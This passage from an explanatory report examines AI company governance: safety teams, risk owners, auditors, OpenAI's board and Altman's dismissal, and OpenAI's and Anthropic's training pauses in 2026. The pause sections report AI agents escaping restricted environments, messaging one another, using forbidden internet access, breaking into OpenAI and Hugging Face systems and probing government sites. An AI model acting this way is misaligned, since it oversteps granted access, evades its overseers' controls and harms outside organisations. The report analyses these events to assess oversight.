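There is also a bias in the other direction. Employees who own shares may keep quiet to protect the company's value, and anyone who wants another job in the industry has a reason not to offend it. The public also doesn't hear about arguments that safety staff win in private. The Wall Street Journal reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI confirmed it, so similar decisions may have gone unreported. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing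 the Frontier*, which suggests that concern extends beyond a few people who left.

Some critics have competing interests. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after he left OpenAI. His move doesn't make his account of his team's compute wrong, and other people supported that account. Kokotajlo is harder to accuse of self-interest, because he was prepared to lose a large sum to speak.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to learning about training. An employee who revealed the name, date or test results of an unreleased model might break a contract and help competitors, so insiders tend to speak about culture, pressure and priorities instead. None of the accounts above identifies a training run that management continued after a safety team asked to stop it.

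There is therefore fairly good evidence that safety staff at OpenAI have lacked resources and lost arguments about speed, but much weaker evidence that they have tried and failed to stop a training run.

### Named risk owners and internal auditors

Other industries usually assign responsibility for safety to people with defined duties and access to the board. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same in AI. For each major risk, a company would name a risk owner who is personally responsible for managing it. The board would oversee management's decisions, and independent auditors would challenge them.

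One proposed system starts with a limit on acceptable risk, such as at most a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts then work out which test results would show that a model was approaching the limit, and how well the safeguards would have to work at that point. If a model reached that result and the safeguards weren't good enough, development would have to stop until they were.

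Most of this work can happen before training, leaving mainly the model testing for later. A written limit would also show the consequences of a choice companies now make implicitly. For instance, a 10% chance each year adds up to about 65% over ten years, which many people would consider unacceptable.

Campos and colleagues take much of their evidence from aviation and nuclear power. US aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers at nuclear plants estimate the chance of an accident by tracing how individual faults could combine.

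Engineering methods for estimating risk may not transfer well to frontier models. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times and measure how often it fails, but each frontier model is new and its dangerous abilities are hard to forecast, so a precise risk estimate could give false confidence. Even without knowing the exact probability of a disaster, a company can name a responsible person and require a pause when safeguards fall short.

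Naming a risk owner could also make matters worse if that person can't delay a run, because they may take the blame when something goes wrong. OpenAI's leads for its three main risks already resemble risk owners, but it isn't clear that any of them can refuse a run.

Internal auditors, by contrast, check whether a company's controls work, and they report directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that auditors examine the model, the systems around it, and how the company makes decisions. For a training run, auditors could check whether the dangerous-capability tests were sound, whether the monitoring system recorded what the model did, and whether managers had overridden objections from safety staff.

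Directors need a source of information that doesn't depend on the managers they supervise, which is a better argument for internal audit than how common it is. Internal audit is standard in listed companies, banks and public bodies, but large banks had internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis, so its wide use doesn't prove that it prevents disasters. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for this kind of checking and report the results to the board or its equivalent.

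One objection is that a yearly audit would miss most of the decisions it was meant to inform. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, and they suggest auditing different subjects on different schedules. Tests of a model become outdated quickly, whereas rules about who can stop a run change less often and are cheaper to audit.

Auditors would also need rare technical skills and access to valuable secrets. Outside auditors are more independent, but giving them access creates more chances for a leak. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, with a chief auditor inside the company and specialists from outside. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but the chief auditor would still work for the company.

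Auditors normally have no power to stop anything themselves. They depend on directors who are willing to act, which may be a problem in companies led by their founders. At OpenAI, Altman's allies have filled the board that can dismiss him, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation. If that is right, an auditor could accurately warn the directors about a training run and still fail to stop it.

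## What have boards been told?

The best evidence about what AI company executives tell their boards comes from OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and agreed within five days to take him back. Former directors have since testified that Altman failed to inform them, or misinformed them, about safety reviews, ChatGPT's launch and changes to GPT-4. Nearly all their complaints about models concern release. No known testimony describes the board voting on whether to train a model.

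### What the law asks of directors

A board oversees a company without running it from day to day. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest spending, such as long data-centre contracts, and oversees the company's main risks.

In 2023, OpenAI's board was the board of a nonprofit, which has a mission but no owners. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony was uncontroversial.

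Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations. Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings major risks to their attention, and not to knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win lawsuits over this duty, but Delaware's Supreme Court let one go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. Managers had seen warning signs for years, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for discussing food safety, which the court considered essential to a company that made only ice cream.

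By the same reasoning, directors of a company that mainly builds frontier models should have a regular way to learn about the models' dangers. The duty is to have a working reporting system, and it probably doesn't require the board to approve each training run.

Courts also defer to directors' business judgment, presuming that they informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed a decision was in the company's interest. Directors may normally rely on what officers tell them, so a board that approved a dangerous training run after hearing the chief executive's assurances would probably not be liable, unless it had reason to doubt them. The same deference would protect a board that cancelled a profitable run because it thought the risk was too high.

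Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. They can therefore give up some profit for safety, but the law doesn't specify how much.

A Delaware director can also demand to see the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. This right is of little use to a director who doesn't know a training run exists.

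### What OpenAI's directors say they learned

OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. In their statement, they accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

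Former OpenAI director Helen Toner said on The TED AI Show, a podcast, in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so directors could hardly tell how well those processes worked. She said Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for any one incident, but after years of them the four directors who fired him no longer believed what he told them.

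In a 2025 deposition quoted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, McCauley confirmed six incidents as reasons for the dismissal. Several involve the deployment safety board, a joint body with Microsoft that reviewed models and features before release and was separate from OpenAI's board of directors.

| Incident | Stage | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | Release | Toner later found that it had approved only one |
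| Altman didn't tell directors that a GPT-4 test in India had gone ahead without the safety board's review | Testing on the public, before general release | Microsoft later confirmed the test |
| Altman didn't tell directors about ChatGPT before its launch | Release | Two other former directors gave the same account |
| Altman misreported legal advice about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review | Release | Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that his statement was false |
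| Altman delayed adding an AI safety expert to the board | None (board membership) | Toner agreed that he had dragged his feet |
| Altman falsely claimed that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board | None (board membership) | Toner said he had lied to other directors to push her out |

The evidence about ChatGPT is the most consistent. Toner testified that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, includes both accounts. Zilis is close to Musk and has children with him, but on this point she agrees with directors who have no such tie.

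OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research preview, and few people expected it to become so popular. That may explain why nobody thought to tell the board beforehand. The underlying model had finished training early that year, so a warning just before the launch would have come many months too late for directors to influence it.

Zilis left the board in early 2023. If the whole board had complained before she left, the directors knew at least eight months before they dismissed Altman that they couldn't count on being told about important launches. Toner said the directors had tried to set up better procedures.

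The clearest example of directors receiving a false answer about a safety review, rather than no answer, concerns three enhancements to GPT-4, a model that OpenAI had already trained. The enhancements came up in the winter of 2022. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes them as "somewhat controversial".

In the GPT-4 Turbo incident, Altman made the disputed statement to Murati. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she testified Altman had falsely told her the legal department didn't think the model needed to go through the deployment safety board. Directors learned about the incident from screenshots.

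There is good evidence that Altman misreported the legal advice, but much less that OpenAI skipped the review. Sutskever included the incident in a memo to the outside directors, but acknowledged in his deposition that he had relied on Murati and hadn't asked the company's top lawyer. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. Schizer testified that a board could not accept an unreviewed release followed by a false explanation, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove those facts.

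### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever's memo ran to 52 pages and accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The outside directors had asked for the memo, and he sent it only to them because he expected Altman to find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them. He used a disappearing email because he worried it would leak.

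The memo gave the directors information that Altman would not have given them, but they didn't check it thoroughly. Most of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever named other people who might have confirmed or corrected particular claims, but he did not speak to several of them. He also didn't recall the directors discussing whether to speak to them. He later said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

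The directors also lacked technical help. Before the dismissal, they had considered several AI safety experts for the board, including Ajeya Cotra, now at METR. Toner testified that Altman contributed to the deadlock over adding one and generally proposed people with commercial experience instead. An expert could have asked questions about safety results that other directors might not have known to ask. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, testified that she worried the directors who joined after the dispute had less safety experience than those who left.

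### Altman's replies and the WilmerHale review

At the trial, Altman said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and regretted the "misunderstandings" with the board. According to a later part of the Verge coverage by Lopatto and Field, he also testified that the directors had refused to explain what he had been less than candid about. Directors had also complained that Altman hadn't disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's startup investment fund, though that complaint didn't concern training or release. He replied that he had held the fund temporarily for tax reasons and had never received money from it.

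These answers may explain the fund, but they don't explain the statements about safety reviews. Altman could have made an honest mistake about the GPT-4 enhancements if he misunderstood what the deployment safety board had approved. Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for the whole list, because Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all describe similar behavior. But the four weren't independent witnesses to every incident, since much of the memo came from Murati and the directors had discussed the same evidence with each other.

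OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Sam Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and found a breakdown of trust. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development.

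Three of the six incidents on McCauley's list involve safety reviews, but the list is compatible with that last finding if the directors doubted Altman's honesty and did not think any particular product was dangerous. Toner's account supports this reading, and Murati described her own criticism as entirely about management. But a board that can't trust what it hears about safety reviews can't be confident that the products are safe. OpenAI never published the full findings. Zilis testified that this troubled her more than anything else about the affair, because the public never learned what had happened.

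### What Musk's lawsuit added

Musk, who co-founded the company, first sued in February 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026. On May 18 an advisory jury found after about two hours that Musk had filed his claims too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman*. Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

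The verdict rested on timing, so it didn't establish whether Altman had misled his board. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that it left the allegations about his conduct largely unresolved. The lawsuit's main contribution was to put claims from podcasts and news stories into sworn testimony. It also showed how much of Sutskever's memo was secondhand, which weakened the directors' case even though Musk's side had called for the evidence.

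None of this testimony is impartial. Musk owns a rival AI developer, and his lawyers chose many of the questions. Altman was defending his job and reputation, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the dispute. The most reliable claims are those that several witnesses support and nobody seems to have denied, such as the claim that the board did not know about ChatGPT's launch beforehand.

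One of the exhibits is an October 2015 email, sent two months before OpenAI's public announcement, in which Altman proposed a safety board that would hold a "second key" for releasing work, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. That key would not have let the board stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

### What the board could have learned about GPT-4

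OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the safety appendix of its technical report. The company kept adjusting the model's behaviour until it released the model about seven months later.

| Date | Event | What directors could still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2022 | OpenAI trains GPT-4 | Whether to start or continue the run |
| Summer 2022 | Executives demonstrate GPT-4 to the board | Security, further training, testing and release |
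| Late 2022 | Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India; Altman tells directors about the approved enhancements | Further testing, safeguards and release |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launches a Bing chatbot that runs on GPT-4 | OpenAI's own release |
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Restrictions on use, or withdrawal |

If OpenAI's directors had first heard about GPT-4 in March 2023, the model would already have been finished for seven months. During that time, staff and more than 50 outside experts tested it, Microsoft made it available to the public, and thieves could have stolen its weights. If training had taken three months, the directors would have learned of the run ten months after it started. They could still have delayed the release or asked for more safeguards, but OpenAI would already have spent the money to train the model.

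Toner testified that executives showed GPT-4 to OpenAI's directors in the summer of 2022, at or near the end of training. Her account also shows why early information matters, because D'Angelo took his duties more seriously after seeing the model. In April 2023, Altman suggested that D'Angelo should leave the board because of a conflict of interest. Toner saw this as an excuse to remove a director who had become more active.

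The demonstration came too late to affect the launch of the run, and it was a poor substitute for a risk report. A demonstration shows directors some of what a model can do, but they also need to know what testers have found, how well the company protects the weights and when the next run will start. Microsoft's leaders saw GPT-4 at about the same time. Altman demonstrated it at a dinner at Bill Gates's house on August 24, 2022, according to a draft book by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, which Heath quotes.

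It isn't known whether the outside directors heard about GPT-4 before training began. Sutskever and Brockman, who were both directors, must have known because they helped run the company. "Telling the board" can therefore mean very little when half its members are executives. Oversight depends on what the outside directors learn, and Sutskever had not often spoken to Toner or McCauley before the 2023 discussions that led to Altman's dismissal.

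### Did the board lack information or power?

Altman was largely responsible for the gaps in what he told OpenAI's board, but the directors share some responsibility for relying on him for so long. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and the outside directors learned about important events from social media and screenshots. This supports the reading that the directors couldn't do their job because they lacked reliable information. But they had a legal right to inspect records, and by early 2023 they had reason to use it. They could also have asked for regular reports from the safety staff or hired their own advisers.

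On the other reading, the board could dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the directors resigned. In a message to Altman and Nadella, an OpenAI executive estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion if Sutskever's were included. Staff might therefore have lost much less money by leaving with Altman than they would in an ordinary resignation.

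Microsoft could also have continued OpenAI's work. Musk's lawyers said in a court filing that Microsoft had rights to the technology OpenAI developed during their agreement, except for artificial general intelligence. So even directors willing to close the company could not have been sure that doing so would stop the development of its models. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed and changed sides to save the company.

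Toner gave a somewhat different explanation for the staff revolt. She said employees heard that they had to choose between Altman's return without conditions and the end of OpenAI, and that many who had bad experiences with him were afraid to speak. Some also expected to make a lot of money from an upcoming share sale. In the eventual compromise, Altman returned as chief executive but not, at first, as a director, and D'Angelo kept his board seat.

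Both readings are partly right, and the board's lack of information made its lack of power worse. The directors told almost nobody about their plan because they expected Altman to undermine them. That secrecy kept them from checking the evidence widely or preparing executives for the decision. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, yet she testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and supported Altman's return. If the directors had presented verified examples on the first day, more executives might have backed them. That probably wouldn't have been enough, given how much money employees and Microsoft stood to lose.

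Financial pressure explains the reversal better than poor information does, but poor information helps explain why the directors acted so late and so drastically. Directors who hear about a training run before it starts can ask for test results or a few weeks' delay, and neither request gives employees much reason to leave. OpenAI's directors instead let their distrust build until they saw dismissal as the only remedy. A request for a delay still works only if the chief executive carries it out, and the events of November 2023 made the threat of dismissal less believable.

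## Has a company stopped training for safety reasons?

OpenAI has twice stopped part of its training for safety reasons. In the summer of 2026 it stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. In September it stopped again for 11 days. Both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's models had acted without permission. Anthropic also paused some training at about that time. Neither company is known to have halted pretraining for safety reasons. The best-known cancelled runs at other companies ended because of poor results or technical trouble.

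### The July incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their restricted environment and broke into computer systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed an agent leaving messages for others and some forbidden internet use in late May. OpenAI was then training several new research models. In early July, agents caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it didn't know about the messages or how much they mattered. OpenAI fixed the faults it had found and restarted the tests. It discovered the break-in after a security alert on July 19 and disclosed its involvement two days later.

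The company therefore had evidence in May that might have justified a pause, but it didn't reach the people handling the problem in July. According to 杨's Wallstreetcn article *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged another mistake: OpenAI already had tools that could detect what a model intended to do, but hadn't applied them to these tests because it had underestimated the model.

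After the break-in, OpenAI paused inference (running a model to produce output) for frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Reinforcement learning can't proceed without inference, because the model has to attempt tasks before anyone can score them. OpenAI restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could safely resume. It also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs.

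### The evidence about Astra

OpenAI was also worried about Astra, a model it was still developing. On August 7, it determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said Astra had done well enough in preliminary tests that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", according to an article on the website of US Rep. Lieu's office.

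Failing to rule out an ability is weaker evidence than finding it, but it can be a good reason to act. Anthropic had used similar reasoning when it strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's firmer finding came 25 days later, on September 1, when *Path to Astra* designated the model Critical. OpenAI's August statements gave its conclusion but not the test scores behind it, so outsiders couldn't judge how close the case was.

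According to OpenAI, some Astra training and testing already met the new security requirements and could continue. Many other jobs stayed paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) reported more broadly that OpenAI had paused the model's development, but it is an AI-generated summary and less reliable on this point than OpenAI's own account.

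OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra soon after the finding. By September 11, heavy use of the model had left the company so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

### The August announcement

OpenAI announced its slowdown on August 18, after completing a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened the security of its research systems and extended its monitoring to more training runs. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it made the announcement.

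Before starting that larger run, OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller ones that the model behaved as intended and the safeguards worked. It didn't publish what test results would be good enough. That requirement is still more informative than a promise to be careful, because it ties a particular run to evidence that researchers can collect before starting it. It also shows that a company can put off the most expensive step while it learns from cheaper ones.

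The announcement covered only reinforcement learning and related work. OpenAI didn't report stopping pretraining, so it may have continued building the base models for later products. Sam Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026).

Altman told TIME that safety was more important than any company's momentum. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) draws on that interview. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, as saying, "We are very far from everything running back to normal." According to 杨, Altman said Astra's training had been paused for more than two weeks. That could be consistent with the official two-week figure, since many Astra jobs remained paused after other work had resumed. Executives didn't estimate how long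 the new procedures would delay future models.

### The September pause

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment on September 20, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The model gained limited internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story in The Jakarta Post.

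The public learned of this pause several days later. On Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, places the decision to pause just hours later. But Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day suspension, which would have begun on September 20, the day of the escape. If so, OpenAI stopped training five days before the disclosure that seemed to prompt the decision.

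OpenAI said that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. On September 28, while training was stopped, it published its proposals for safety cases and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It restarted training three days later. There is no known statement about whether anyone wrote a safety case for the restarted runs, or whether a colleague reviewed one.

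OpenAI didn't announce the restart until October 23, after 22 days of renewed training. It had tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that the internet restriction will stay until OpenAI considers its safeguards good enough. The restriction is easier to understand than a general promise of better safeguards, but outsiders can't verify it.

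Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote about the September pause again on November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wrote that pausing training and testing had come "at a real competitive cost". KSL adds that OpenAI had to resume internal use of its most advanced systems. The September pause therefore seems to have covered more kinds of work than the two-week pause in the summer.

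The table below lists the known stoppages. "Not disclosed" means the information isn't in any known OpenAI statement. OpenAI hasn't disclosed who ordered any of the stoppages, how many runs it stopped, or whether the Safety and Security Committee took part.

| When | What stopped | How long | What had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Frontier models that could run code or use tools with possible internet access | Different for each job; dates **not disclosed** | A more secure way to run each job |
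| Summer, before August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks; dates **not disclosed** | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
| On hold by August 18 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Start of the hold and its end **not disclosed** | Better evidence of alignment from smaller runs; required result **not disclosed** |
| Still paused on August 18 | Many Astra training and testing jobs | Dates **not disclosed** | A move to systems that met stricter security requirements |
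| September 20 to October 1 | Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Tighter security and no internet access during frontier training; the test for resuming **not disclosed** |

### Did OpenAI's rules require it to stop?

The Preparedness Framework calls for a halt when a model reaches Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. That rule may explain some of the restrictions on Astra, but not why the summer pause began. A two-week pause that had ended by August 18 must have started by August 4. On August 7, at least three days later, OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical. Staff could have acted on earlier signs, but not on a formal finding.

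The framework explains the other stoppages even less well. OpenAI froze work in July because its models had broken into other systems, and stopped in September because a model had escaped again. Its known statements about these decisions don't mention a capability threshold. 杨 reports that Pachocki also said some of the August measures went beyond the framework.

Altman's explanation suggests that OpenAI relied on its own judgment. He wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to SmarterX. He told reporters that no single event had been decisive. In an interview quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he said researchers had seen several worrying results as the models improved faster than expected, including "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased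 models.

This explanation fits the record best. OpenAI's leaders chose which work to stop, kept their near-term releases, and decided when the safeguards were good enough. A company whose models have just broken into another company has strong reasons to stop similar work, whatever its policy requires. But OpenAI's leaders could also have chosen to continue, and they hadn't paused after the warning signs in May.

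Staff below OpenAI's leadership also seem to have supported the decision. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who described "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers". Outsiders don't know who proposed the pause, so they can't tell whether safety staff had to persuade Altman or he already agreed.

### Did outside pressure force the decision?

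OpenAI was under pressure. The break-in was public, the UK AI Security Institute had reported misbehaviour by OpenAI and Anthropic models, and members of Congress were proposing new controls. In July, employees of several AI companies had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Some people in the industry saw the OpenAI and Anthropic pauses as a direct result, according to Fortune (2026).

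The letter is weak evidence of outside pressure, though, because Pachocki signed it and OpenAI endorsed it within hours of its publication. Some of the people asking for a way to slow down could slow OpenAI down themselves. The letter may have made a pause easier to defend, but it probably didn't force one on unwilling leaders.

Public pressure had grown by September. Siddiqui reports that after resignations, warnings from former researchers and new disclosures about the agents, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. He said this at least nine days before the September escape, so the company's leaders were already thinking about slowing down. The escape still better explains the date of the pause, particularly if training stopped the same day. California's lawsuit against OpenAI came in November, too late to have caused either pause.

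OpenAI's investors were pressing against a pause. According to 刘, the company's revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed that OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic. A pause that delayed future products would have been hard to justify to them on commercial grounds.

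A company might also stop a training run because it is short of chips and needs them to serve customers. This motive fits September better than the summer, because the known shortage came after Astra's release. But OpenAI gave the escape as its reason in September, and in August it said it was moving compute to alignment research and monitoring. The shortage may have made pausing easier without being the reason for it.

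### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It hasn't published the total cost or the length of the delays. Forlini (2026) also reported the pause and the new security measures in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

The most precise figure is the 20% overhead for monitoring, which is a share of the compute used to run the monitored models, not of all OpenAI's compute. In November, Brockman said that after the break-in, OpenAI had told a quarter of the engineers working on its production systems to pause work on new features and focus on safety, according to InternetUA's *Небезпечна ідея. Сем Альтман виступив проти передавання контролю над майбутнім ШІ* (2026).

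The direct cost of idle chips was probably modest. If a large run costs about $11 million a day, leaving the chips idle for 11 days would waste about $120 million, or less than 2% of OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter. OpenAI may have had several runs going, but it could also have used many of the chips for other work. The lost time probably mattered more, since rivals kept training and engineers had put off other projects.

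### Can outsiders check that training stopped?

The evidence for the pauses comes mostly from OpenAI. Reporters interviewed its executives, but no outside organisation is known to have confirmed from company records which runs stopped and when they restarted. METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the models' misalignment in the July incident, not the pauses.

刘 describes readers' doubts about the August announcement. Some asked how anyone outside OpenAI could tell that its systems were now secure enough. Others called the pause marketing, or worried that companies would start blaming safety when training runs went badly. 刘 points out that outsiders would struggle to tell whether safety was the real reason.

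That suspicion doesn't fit this case very well, though it is reasonable, because companies do abandon models that disappoint them. Customers used Astra so heavily after its release that OpenAI ran short of compute, which would be odd for a failed model. The largest run seems not to have started when OpenAI put it on hold, so it had produced no bad results for OpenAI to hide. The break-in was also real, and Hugging Face had disclosed it before OpenAI did.

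The marketing explanation is harder to dismiss, since a company can pause for a good reason and also benefit from the publicity. But the September pause also drew attention to a second failure of OpenAI's safeguards, two months after the first. Axios more usefully warned that the announcements did not mean OpenAI or Anthropic was stopping. Both were slowing some releases, and OpenAI had paused some work.

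### Anthropic's pause

In August, Anthropic saw no need to follow OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Axios reported that Anthropic argued its guardrails already prevented misbehaviour that might require a pause.

Two weeks later, Anthropic had also paused some training. Fortune reported on September 2 that the pause was connected to incidents involving Anthropic's models, and that the company would work with METR on an outside review. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed both pauses but wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively".

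Anthropic's pause was probably discretionary as well. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy has no general rule that would have required it, and the company says it can pause whenever it sees fit. The pause is less well documented than OpenAI's, and no known public account establishes which runs stopped, who decided or how long the pause lasted. The change of position within two weeks shows that a company's confidence in its safeguards can quickly become outdated.

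### Runs that stopped for other reasons

Training runs often stop for technical reasons. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 466 interruptions over 54 days of pretraining its largest Llama 3 model, or almost nine a day. Of these, 419 were unexpected, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automated systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant manual work. A two-week safety pause is therefore unusual because of its length and purpose, not because runs are hard to stop.

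Companies also abandon or delay models for technical reasons. The Information reported in 2023 that OpenAI had abandoned Arrakis, a model meant to be cheaper to run, because it was less efficient than the company had hoped. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release of its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. The same year, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. None of these reports mentions safety as a reason.

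Security and safety are harder to separate in OpenAI's case. Security usually means keeping out intruders who might, for example, steal a model's weights, but in July the intruders were OpenAI's own models. Better network security could contain them, but it wouldn't change their tendency to break in, so OpenAI also asked for better evidence of alignment before it started its largest run.

Most other delays for safety have come after training. In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 to allow more safety tests, because the company couldn't take the weights back once they were published. OpenAI released the model the following month. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause on November 30, 2026, also applied to releases. In each case, the company could withhold a model from customers while continuing to train the next one.

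## What must companies tell governments about training?

A company that plans to offer a frontier model in the European Union must tell the European Commission how much compute it expects to use for training, in some cases before training begins. No current US law is known to require such notice. California's law and a similar New York law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, focus on published safety policies, internal use and serious incidents. None of these laws requires a company to ask permission before training a model.

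### Before a run

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", such as a serious threat to public safety across the EU, if its developer trains it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, but, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, a company can estimate it before training and others can verify it afterwards.

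Once a company knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, it has at most two weeks to notify the European Commission. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies should estimate training compute before the main pretraining run, since they have to set aside the chips by then. The estimate should include the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating private synthetic data, even samples the company throws away. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended counting only the large pretraining run, which is simpler. The EU's broader count fits current practice better, because developers now use so much compute for reinforcement learning.

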